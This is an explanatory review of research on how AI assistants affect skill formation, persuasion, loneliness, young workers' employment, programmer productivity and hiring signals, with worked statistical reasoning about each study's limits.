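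Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 people who already knew how to program. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library new to them. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The group with the assistant did not complete the tasks significantly faster and scored 17% lower on the quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The 17% seems to mean percentage points, since The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* gives average scores of roughly 50% and 65%.

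With 26 people per group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.8 or more, so its estimate may well be too high, as significant results from small studies tend to be. The researchers also told participants to work as fast as they could, which encourages people to let the assistant do the work. An engineer with a week to learn the library might use the assistant differently.

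Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six patterns in how people used the assistant. Average quiz scores ranged from 65% to 86% in the three patterns where people asked for explanations or otherwise kept thinking for themselves, and from 24% to 39% in the other three. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the higher scores may not be due to asking for explanations. Curious programmers may ask more questions and also learn more without any assistant. Each pattern also included only about four people.

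*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* has the same difficulty. In this 2026 experiment, participants solved logic puzzles without help, then with help available on request, then without help again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse in the last round, but this may be because people who were struggling asked more. The GPT Tutor experiment is better evidence that how people use a model matters, because the version designed to make pupils think was assigned at random.

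Worse unaided scores matter less if people will always have a model at hand. Shen and Tamkin argue that somebody still has to check the model's code, and their quiz tested the skills needed to do so: finding errors, reading code and understanding the concepts. Their argument seems right for software that could injure people if it fails, but it is less persuasive for a programmer who uses a library only once.

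### From an experiment to a population

A rough estimate of the effect on a whole population multiplies three numbers:

average shift = effect on those exposed × share exposed × share of the effect that lasts

If a conversation shifts opinion by 4 points, 5% of people have such a conversation, and 40% of the shift lasts, average opinion in the population shifts by 4 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.08 points. If individual opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, this shift is about 0.003 standard deviations, and a study comparing an exposed population with an unexposed one would need roughly 1.5 million people in each group to detect it.

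All three numbers are uncertain, some more than others. The size of the effect depends on what the conversation replaces. It is about 4 points if a campaign replaces its best human persuaders with AI, since that is roughly the models' lead over coached debaters, and about 13 if people would otherwise have talked to nobody. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the 2026 follow-up, about 14% remained after a median of ten months. Forty per cent is therefore a reasonable figure for a conversation shortly before an election, but much too high for one the year before. The decay also seems to slow, because a loss of 60% every month would have left almost nothing after ten.

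Each of these two numbers could be wrong by a factor of about three, but the share of people exposed could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Some chatbot users talk about politics, but the experiments measured only conversations of around ten minutes with a model that argues for one side. Campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly hold such conversations by text message, but there is no public count of them. According to the 2025 study, it is also doubtful that many people would sit through a long, fact-filled political argument without payment.

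| Share exposed | Average shift if 40% lasts | Average shift if 14% lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.008 points | 0.003 points |
| 5% | 0.08 points | 0.03 points |
| 50% | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

The formula assumes that the people exposed respond like paid participants, have one conversation each, and influence nobody else. It also doesn't account for opponents. If one side reaches 5% of people and the other reaches 4% with an equally persuasive model, only the difference of one percentage point counts, and the average shift drops from 0.08 points to 0.016. Repeated conversations could increase the shift, but nobody has yet tested whether their effects add up.

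In learning, persistence is the least known of the three, because these experiments tested people within hours. It could exceed 100%, since a pupil who misses one topic may struggle with the next. The question is hard to settle because, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes, controlled studies can measure what people learn only on a small scale, while usage data cover millions of people but don't record what they learn. For health advice, exposure is better known. A survey cited by Bean and colleagues found that one in six American adults consulted a chatbot about health at least once a month. The effect is uncertain, because it was measured in people who only pretended to be ill.

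A shift of 0.08 points would rarely decide an election. Even on the generous assumption that every point of opinion became a percentage point of votes, it would change the winner only where the margin was below 0.16 points. But this figure is an average over everyone, and a campaign would not spread its effort evenly. If it concentrated on one closely fought district and reached half the voters there, the shift there would be 0.8 points, while the national average would barely move.

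Small average effects also matter when the few people affected have a lot to lose. Suppose 10 million people ask a chatbot about their symptoms instead of searching the web, and 1% of them need an ambulance. If using the chatbot lowered the share of that 1% who call an ambulance by 2 percentage points, 2,000 fewer people would call. That is 0.02% of everyone who asked. The health experiment could not have detected a 2-point difference even if all its scenarios had been emergencies.

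## Surveys, panels and experiments on chatbots and loneliness

The experiments on persuasion and health advice mostly measured the effect of a single conversation. Loneliness develops over weeks or months and depends on the rest of a person's life, so researchers have also studied it with surveys, year-long panels and experiments lasting up to a month. Some of these studies found that chatbots relieved loneliness, some that they made no difference, and some that they made it worse. The results differ mostly because the studies made different comparisons.

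### One survey of 20,000 people

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2026, reports a survey of 20,847 people. About one in ten used generative AI every day, and daily users had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. Odds are the number of people with a condition divided by the number without it, so the share of people with depression differs by less than 30%. If 20% of other people were at least moderately depressed, about 24.5% of daily users would be.

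The survey measured depressive symptoms, which often go together with loneliness but are not the same thing. With so many respondents, the link between AI use and these symptoms is unlikely to be due to chance. But AI use might make people depressed, depressed people might turn to AI, or losing a job might lead to both. A larger survey would not distinguish between these explanations. Adjusting for age or income removes only the differences the researchers measured, and users can differ from non-users in unexpected ways. Crédoc, a French research centre, found that people who use AI for emotional support, friendship or romance have a more active social life than average, although the AI does not relieve their loneliness.

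### Asking the same people again

With a panel, researchers can check which change came first. The usual method is a cross-lagged analysis, which estimates two equations together:

later loneliness = a × earlier loneliness + b × earlier chatbot use

later chatbot use = c × earlier chatbot use + d × earlier loneliness

Both b and d can be positive. A positive b means that among people who were equally lonely at the start, those who used chatbots more were lonelier later. A positive d means that among people who used chatbots equally at the start, the lonelier ones used them more later.

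Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, more social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

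Measurement error can produce this kind of pattern. Suppose chatbot use has no effect on loneliness, nobody's loneliness changes, and lonelier people use chatbots more, with a correlation of 0.3. Suppose also that only 60% of the variation in answers to a single question reflects real differences in loneliness. Two people who give the same answer in the first survey may then not be equally lonely. The heavier user is probably lonelier and will tend to report more loneliness in the next survey. Each additional SD of use would therefore appear to raise later loneliness by about 0.1 SD, even though the true effect is zero. If 90% of the variation were real, the false effect would be only about 0.03 SD. Measurement error may explain why Folk and Dunn's two measures give different results, but chatbots may also affect emotional isolation sooner than they affect broader social connection.

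Researchers who survey the same people three or more times can compare each person's loneliness and chatbot use with that person's usual levels, which removes the effect of permanent differences between people. They still can't rule out a cause that changes over time, such as a failing marriage that first leads someone to use a chatbot and later makes them lonelier.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, where people talk to chatbots that play characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They conclude that sustained use is associated with lower well-being, and that less time spent with other people largely explains the link. Their well-being scale includes a question about loneliness.

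However, the evidence that heavy chatbot use comes before lower well-being is weak. Intensity of use in the first survey did not directly predict well-being a year later, after adjusting for earlier well-being and later use (β = −0.03, p = 0.51). The statistically significant result is the product of two associations, and it is only about −0.03 SD. Heavy users in the first survey tended to remain heavy users, and heavy users in the second survey reported lower well-being in that same survey. Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only in the second survey, so the order of events is unknown there too. Someone who moves to a city where she knows nobody might see fewer people, talk to Character.AI more and feel worse, all because of the move.

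Only 37% of participants came back for the second survey, mostly because the others were no longer active on Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them. People with lower well-being were more likely to return, and intensive users were less likely. Zhang and colleagues corrected for measured differences like these, but they acknowledge that this can't remove bias from unmeasured ones.

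### A trial that left the amount of use to chance and choice

In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of emotional use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional cues in conversations. This part of the work covered more than 40 million interactions and included surveys of selected users, according to Engadget's *Joint studies from OpenAI and MIT found links between loneliness and ChatGPT use*. The finding suggests that a study of average users could miss most of the people who are emotionally involved with a chatbot, especially since few conversations concern relationships.

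The second study was a four-week trial with about 1,000 people. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, such as personal or impersonal ones. They did not assign how much people talked to the chatbot, and they had no comparison group without one.

The trial became known for finding that heavier users were lonelier and socialised less. This is a correlation, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot. The pattern held for every version, but people who were already lonely may have had more time to chat. Random assignment can only show whether one version was better than another, and there was no simple answer. Phang and colleagues describe the impact of voice as "highly nuanced", since it varied with people's initial emotional state and how long they used the chatbot. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't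 show whether using ChatGPT for a month made people lonelier than they would otherwise have been.

### Giving people a chatbot to talk to

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) tested chatbots designed for conversation. Knowledge at Wharton reports that a 15-minute chat with a friendly, empathetic chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person. A chatbot that was helpful but not empathetic had a small effect, and a useless one had none. Loneliness also fell when people talked to the friendly chatbot every day for a week. De Freitas describes this relief as temporary in the Harvard Gazette's *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (2026).

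A trial at the University of British Columbia (UBC) tested whether a chatbot's effect on loneliness lasts. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that researchers assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student they did not know, some chatted with "Sam", a chatbot designed to be a caring friend, and some wrote a one-sentence diary entry. The students answered a standard loneliness questionnaire before the study and on day 15.

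The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a fellow student and by about 2% in each of the other two groups. According to 404 Media, students sent eight to ten messages a day whether they were texting a person or the chatbot, Sam, so the amount of texting does not explain the difference. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Lead author Ruo-Ning Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it, and students responded in kind more often when they were texting a person.

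Students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the diary. The chatbot helped in the moment, as in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, but had no detectable effect on loneliness two weeks later. Each group had only about 100 students, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.4 SD, or somewhat less after adjusting for earlier scores, so the trial could easily have missed a small benefit or harm. Its senior author, Elizabeth Dunn, notes that students have many opportunities to meet people, and that a chatbot might be more valuable to isolated older adults.

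In a much larger experiment, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*) asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. The experiment had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov (2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*). Although the people assigned to the conversations found them pleasant on average, they became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives than the comparison group, reported more depressive feelings, and ate dinner alone more often.

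Dinners are useful evidence here because people can count them, whereas a rating of loneliness depends more on mood and on what participants think the researchers expect. The results are also less open to the charge of picking favourable outcomes, because the analysis plan, Fréget, Reshef and Senik's *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), listed the outcomes in advance and gave reasons why the conversations might help and why they might harm. The researchers planned for 8,000 people to finish, enough to detect an effect of 0.06 SD. A statistically significant effect in a study this large can still be very small for any one person.

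Being told to discuss personal matters every day also differs from choosing to. Someone who opens a chatbot after a bad day may gain more than someone who has to find a problem to talk about every evening.

### Taking AI assistants away

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took AI assistants away from people who already used them. Economists had used deactivation experiments to study Facebook. The design is useful when a technology has spread so widely that few people have never tried it.

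The researchers recruited 625 Americans who had used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them, and only 3.2% of their conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. All had said they would give up AI for $40 a week, so the sample excluded anyone who valued it more.

Participants were randomly assigned to go without AI assistants for either 14 days (306 people) or one day (319 people, the control group). Giving the control group a similar task was meant to make participants less likely to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and to keep drop-out similar in the two groups.

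A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services. It also checked the list of recent conversations in each participant's ChatGPT account, including those on a phone. It could miss someone who used a different assistant on a phone, so the researchers also asked participants whether they had cheated. Among those who completed the final survey, 81.4% of the two-week group and 91.6% of the control group had complied fully. The main analysis kept people in their assigned group whether or not they complied, so it probably understates the effect of complete abstinence.

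| Outcome during the two weeks | Difference from control (SD) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
| Daily social interactions | +0.15 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | No, but the gap grew significantly over time |
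| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | No |

Emotional state and broader psychological well-being did not change significantly either. The p-value for loneliness, 0.028, implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be twice the estimate or close to zero. The researchers had planned the sample to detect effects of at least 0.3 SD. Repeated surveys and baseline scores make an estimate more precise than a simple comparison of two groups would, but a significant result this close to the limit of what the study could detect is still probably an overestimate.

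One plausible explanation is that people who can't ask ChatGPT for a recipe ask a relative. Some participants described doing so, but only 7.7% of the comments about social life mentioned turning to people for something they would have sought from AI. About 42% reported little or no change, and a similar share reported an improvement. If time spent with AI kept people from seeing others, heavier users should benefit more from giving it up, but daily time spent with AI made no difference to the effect. People with older ChatGPT accounts did benefit more, perhaps because they had got further out of the habit of asking other people.

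Another preprint, described in iProfesional's *Un experimento sin ChatGPT en el trabajo midió menos soledad*, supports part of this explanation. In that study, 248 knowledge workers read scenarios and said they would be less likely to ask colleagues for help when AI was in use, though these were only intentions in imaginary situations.

Two weeks after the experiment, 442 people answered a follow-up survey. Those who had given up AI for two weeks were still 0.16 SD less lonely than the control group, and they reported using AI less. But among the 326 who shared their ChatGPT usage data, the two groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time. The usage data vary a great deal, so a real difference could have gone undetected. However, participants knew which group they were in, and those who had managed two weeks without AI may have described both their AI use and their social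 life a little too favourably.

Zhao and colleagues originally planned a simpler comparison of the final survey with the baseline. They report that a version of this comparison, weighted for drop-out, gave results similar in size and direction. OpenAI funded payments to participants but had no role in the design or analysis.

### People who did not finish

Random assignment made the two-week group (306 people) and the control group (319) comparable at the start, but those who finished may not have been. In the two-week group, 263 people (85.9%) completed the final survey, compared with 237 (74.3%) in the control group. The bonus for full compliance may explain the gap, since it was $80 in the two-week group and $5.71 in the control group.

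Suppose the bonus persuaded some cheerful but busy people to stay, while similar people in the control group left. The two-week group would then look less lonely at the end even if giving up AI had done nothing. A method called Lee bounds calculates how much difference this could make in the worst case.

1. Assume that everyone who would finish in the control group would also finish in the two-week group. About 74.3% of each group then consists of people who would finish either way.
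2. The two-week group has another 11.7 percentage points of finishers, who stayed only because of their assignment. They make up 11.7 / 85.9, or about 13.6%, of its finishers, which is roughly 36 people.
3. Nobody knows who these 36 are. Remove the 36 loneliest finishers from the two-week group and compare the groups, then put them back, remove the 36 least lonely and compare again. Apart from sampling error, the effect on people who would finish either way lies between the two results.

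If loneliness is normally distributed, removing the highest or lowest 13.6% moves the average by about 0.25 SD. An estimate of −0.10 could then reflect a true effect anywhere from −0.35 to +0.15, which includes no effect and even some benefit from AI.

Baseline scores narrow the range because they explain much of the variation in final loneliness. If baseline and final scores correlate at 0.8, the remaining variation has a standard deviation of 0.6, and trimming moves the average by about 0.15, which is still more than the estimate.

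These are worst cases for a comparison at the final survey. The published estimate also uses the earlier surveys, including answers from people who later left, so drop-out probably affects it less. The effect in a final comparison would disappear only if the 36 people were about 0.64 SD less lonely than the average finisher in their group, even after adjusting for their loneliness at the start. That gap is large but possible. Zhao and colleagues' methods assume that the collected answers account for any relevant differences between those who left and those who stayed. If so, the estimate stands, but the unequal drop-out is a good reason to want a replication before relying on an effect of 0.1 SD.

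The French researchers had planned to apply the same kind of trimming as a check. In a pilot with 1,000 people, they had found no difference in drop-out between the groups, and when drop-out is equal, this method trims nobody.

### Which results conflict

The four experiments changed different things.

| Experiment | Treatment | Comparison | Loneliness with the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes with a friendly chatbot | A person, or a less friendly chatbot | Lower right afterwards, about as low as after talking to a person |
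| UBC | Two weeks of chats with a supportive chatbot | A diary, or texting a fellow student | About the same as with the diary |
| Fréget and colleagues | A personal AI conversation every day for 28 days | Life as usual | Higher |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days without AI assistants | One day without them | Lower |

De Freitas and colleagues' result is compatible with UBC's, because a chat can make someone feel less lonely for an evening without changing how lonely they are two weeks later. UBC's result is also compatible with the French result, because a trial with 100 students per group could not rule out a small rise in loneliness. The UBC trial's comparison group wrote a diary, which may have effects of its own.

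The French experiment and the deactivation experiment both suggest that using AI less reduces loneliness, but neither confirms the other. Louis Fréget told Osmonbekov that personal conversations might reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving people less inclined to see others. This is unlikely to explain the effect on people who used ChatGPT mainly for work, who probably lost the brief contact that comes with asking a colleague a question. Giving up an assistant after years of use may also have a different effect from never having started, since people do not necessarily go back to asking each other questions within two weeks. The French study found a decline in life satisfaction, while the deactivation experiment found no change in well-being. These results are compatible because the French study could detect much smaller effects.

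The experiments found different effects of regular personal conversations with a chatbot. In De Freitas and colleagues' week-long study, daily chats relieved loneliness, while in the French experiment a month of them increased it. The friendly chatbot in the first study may have relieved loneliness better than the general tools that the French participants chose. Or the relief may fade after each chat while the effect of evenings spent alone accumulates. Folk and Dunn's panel also produced different results depending on how the researchers measured loneliness, even though it followed the same people over the same year.

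## Natural experiments and official statistics on jobs, hiring and output

Researchers rely on natural experiments to study how language models affect jobs. They could randomly assign people to use a chatbot or give one up, but they can't bar a random half of employers from using language models. The release of ChatGPT is one natural experiment, because it affected some occupations far more than others. Another came in 2023, when Italy lost access to ChatGPT for a few weeks.

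### Difference-in-differences

The usual method is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group of interest. Call a job exposed if a language model could do much of its work. Suppose employment in exposed jobs falls from 100 to 90 after ChatGPT's release, while employment in other jobs falls from 100 to 97. The estimate is

(90 − 100) − (97 − 100) = −10 − (−3) = −7.

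The other jobs provide an estimate of what would have happened to the exposed jobs without AI. They lost 3, perhaps because the economy was weak, so AI can account for at most 7 of the 10 that exposed jobs lost.

Attributing all 7 to AI assumes **parallel trends**, meaning that employment in both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. Suppose the shift to remote work reduced employment in exposed jobs by 4 and did not affect the others. Employment in exposed jobs would have fallen to 93 even without AI, so AI would account for only 3 of the 7. Researchers usually check whether employment in the two groups moved together before ChatGPT, but that check can't rule out another shock that hit the exposed jobs around the time of its release.

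The estimate also measures a gap between groups, which can differ from the total job loss. If 3 people who would have taken exposed jobs take other jobs instead, employment falls by 3 in one group and rises by 3 in the other. The estimate is then −6, although total employment is unchanged.

### How researchers score exposure

No statistical office records how much of a job a language model could do, so researchers construct a score. Most start from O\*NET, a US government database that divides about a thousand occupations into some 19,000 tasks.

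In *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues had people and GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time needed for each of an occupation's tasks. In a widely used version of their score, a task counts as 1 if a model could do this alone and 0.5 if it would need additional software. An occupation with ten tasks scores (4 + 2 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.5 if a model could halve the time for four tasks alone and for two more with additional software.

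Other scores are based on how people use chatbots. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) used a language model to match 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot to 332 work activities. An activity adds to an occupation's score only if it makes up at least 0.05% of use. How much it adds depends on how often the chatbot completed the task, how often it could handle a substantial part of the activity, and how important the activity is to the occupation.

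These scores correlate at 0.73 with the earlier predictions, so the predictions were broadly right about where people would find models useful. But the scores rose over the nine months of data because the conversations covered a growing variety of activities, so a usage score describes a particular period and product.

How much a language model could help with a task can also differ greatly from how much people use it for that task. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, simulated workers using a chatbot for their tasks. Claude usage was low for 79% of the tasks where the simulations predicted substantial time savings. Anthropic has started asking Claude users what share of their work AI could do alone, but about 30% of respondents have computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers.

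### The dispute over young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, an American payroll company. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. The data show no sign of mass job losses: between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in these firms rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

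By contrast, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three, a difference of 21 percentage points. The study's headline figure of 19% is how far employment in the more exposed occupations fell short of the level it would have reached if it had also grown by 10%, since 0.89 / 1.10 is about 0.81.

Young people's total employment fell by only 1.9%, so the 19% gap does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. The more exposed occupations employed about 57% of the age group, and the decline there lowered the group's total employment by about 6 points. Growth in other occupations added back about 4 points. The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, since departures did not increase.

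Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, which is evidence against causes that would affect everyone in a profession. The gap was 15% in July 2025 and has since widened.

The pattern for young workers is similar under five other exposure scores, but it changes when the score distinguishes how people use a model. The Anthropic Economic Index, which is based on Claude usage, records whether people delegate a task to the model or work on it with the model. Young workers' employment fell by about 10 percentage points for each additional standard deviation of delegation, but had no significant link with collaborative use. A score of potential exposure does not distinguish jobs where people use models to replace work from jobs where they use them to assist with it.

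#### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that researchers have been too quick to blame AI for reduced hiring of beginners. In their account, remote work also makes beginners less worthwhile to hire, because they need supervision and learn from the people around them, and both are harder at a distance. Remote work became common in largely the same occupations that are exposed to AI. Across 683 occupations, the rank correlation between exposure to remote work and exposure to AI is 0.77. Software developers are near the top of both rankings and electricians are near the bottom.

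The study covers 243 million new hires, mostly from online résumés, and 407 million job advertisements in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. When AI exposure was considered alone, each additional standard deviation of exposure was associated with a fall of 1.34 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. Adding exposure to remote work to the same equation reduced the figure for AI to 0.41, while the figure for remote work hardly changed, from 1.69 to 1.42.

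Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same kind of check on the payroll data, using the same measure of remote work. The table compares employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
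| All three | −8.0 |

Remote work explains little of the disagreement between the two studies. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. They conclude that the difference in results comes from the data. Payroll records give workers' ages, but seniority in the résumé data is inferred from job titles and work history, so "junior" may not refer to the same people in the two studies.

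The payroll study also found slower employment growth for young workers in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. This weakens the remote-work explanation, although some of the slowdown may reflect older software, which was reducing clerical work long before ChatGPT.

Lambert and Schindler have evidence that does not depend on exposure scores. Firms that advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later reduced the junior share of their hires by about one percentage point relative to firms with similar scores. But those firms chose remote work, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that such firms were also more likely to adopt generative AI afterwards. If so, part of the apparent effect of remote work could be an effect of AI. Lambert and Schindler could not check this because they had no equally broad record of which firms had adopted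 AI.

Adjusting for education shrinks the payroll estimate much more than adjusting for remote work does. Whether to adjust for education depends on why graduates' jobs declined. The adjustment removes a distortion if the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, but it removes part of AI's effect if models are best at replacing the kind of knowledge that universities teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat −18 and −9 as the ends of a range. With all three adjustments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −19 to +3, which includes zero.

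#### Timing

The parallel-trends assumption did not hold during the pandemic. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall could be the end of a boom. If that were the only cause, the fall should have stopped when the gap returned to its earlier level, but it continued for about another 17 points.

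In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming notes that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Lambert and Schindler date the clear break to late 2022, which is still early for a tool that few firms had adopted. The New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics similarly notes that youth unemployment started to rise before AI spread rapidly. This timing suggests that something other than AI started the decline in junior hiring, but AI could still have prolonged it.

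Evidence on pay gives some further support to the remote-work explanation. Temple University (2026) reports a study by its economist Joshua Mask, who found that new workers earned less in occupations suited to remote work but found no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* concludes that AI is probably not behind the weak labour market. Unemployment has risen over three years for young people both with and without degrees, although graduates are considerably more likely to have jobs exposed to AI. The conclusion is reasonable for the rise that both groups share, but a general slowdown could hide an additional effect on graduates, which would appear as a larger rise in their unemployment.

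#### National data

The gap in the ADP payroll data may not hold nationally. In that data, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13.2 points relative to the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the difference was only 2.2 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points, and differ most on education, health and public administration. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explains some of the difference. Young people may also have found work in small new firms, which the ADP sample largely misses.

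Danish researchers can link surveys of chatbot use to government records of earnings and hours, so they don't need exposure scores. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard did this for 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations. They found essentially no effect on earnings or hours, and their confidence intervals excluded average effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time. Lambert and Schindler, citing this paper, describe the effects as still small two years after ChatGPT's release.

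The Danish result is strong evidence against large early effects on people who already had jobs. It is weaker evidence about young people looking for a job, because people who were not hired have no hours or earnings to compare with a colleague's. Entry-level hiring could therefore have fallen even if the Danish result is correct.

Averages can also hide losses in narrow occupations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of an online freelance platform, where the number of writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Effects should appear early among freelancers because they have no contract that protects them while a client tries out a chatbot. They may move to other platforms, which data from a single platform would not show.

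### When Italy lost ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority took action against OpenAI, which then blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. The block was unrelated to the state of the Italian labour market, and it affected one country on a known date. Kreitmeir and Raschky used it to measure how losing access to ChatGPT affected programmers.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compared the output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after Italy blocked ChatGPT, then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools for bypassing internet blocks. The fall therefore includes time spent restoring access, and the recovery doesn't show that programmers could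 manage without ChatGPT.

Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covers more than 36,000 users and reaches a different result. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Because both papers use the same event, the difference suggests that the estimates depend heavily on the choice of programmers and output measure.

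Even a well-measured ban shows only the short-run effect of losing a tool. Four weeks is too short for firms to change whom they hire, and the model was an early one. Like the experiment that took AI assistants away for two weeks, a ban also provides little evidence about people who had never started using one.

### From code to software that people use

Programming leaves detailed records, so researchers can trace productivity gains from individual programmers to the finished product. Results vary widely even at the individual level. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which programmers finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI, and a study in which experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with it.

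One study follows a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. He measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company has accepted. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

Developers who adopted AI early were already far more productive than their colleagues, so comparing users with non-users would have overstated the tools' effect. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and removed company-wide trends by using colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months as a comparison group. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences, because people adopt at different times.

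A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with use. The company nearly doubled its output in the tenth month. After strict adjustment for company-wide changes, the estimated gain was about 50%. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the exact size of the gain remains uncertain. The company also paid for unlimited use, and He and colleagues consider their results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

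Each reviewer also handled twice as many pull requests. Automated review soon covered more of the code than human review, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The rates at which developers reversed or repaired changes stayed flat, which suggests that immediate faults did not become more common. But programmers also learn through review what their colleagues have built, and counting pull requests would not reveal a loss of that knowledge.

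Productivity gains can shrink further before they reach users. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports findings by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

| Stage | What a rise would show | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Coding activity | Programmers produce more code | Up by as much as 180% |
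| Releases | Projects finish more versions | Up 30% |
| Downloads | People take up more software | No matching rise |

Overloaded reviewers may explain part of the drop between the first two stages, since someone has to check and test code before a release. Downloads also depend on demand, and people do not need three times as many apps just because programmers can write them faster. Downloads are an imperfect proxy for value, because a better version of a program may attract no new users and much business software is never offered for download. Still, the 180% figure probably far overstates what society gained.

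### Cover letters that no longer signal ability

Some spillovers affect a whole market. Before chatbots, tailoring a cover letter to a job took effort, and able workers were more likely to make that effort. Employers could therefore treat a tailored letter as evidence of an applicant's ability.

In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert studied applications on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for individual projects. They used a language model to measure how closely each application was tailored to the job. Employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who sent tailored applications before language models became available, but not afterwards.

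Galdin and Silbert fitted a model of the market to the data and used it to estimate what would happen if written applications carried no information about ability. Employers would hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures come from simulating an extreme case. The direct evidence is that employers stopped paying extra for tailored applications.

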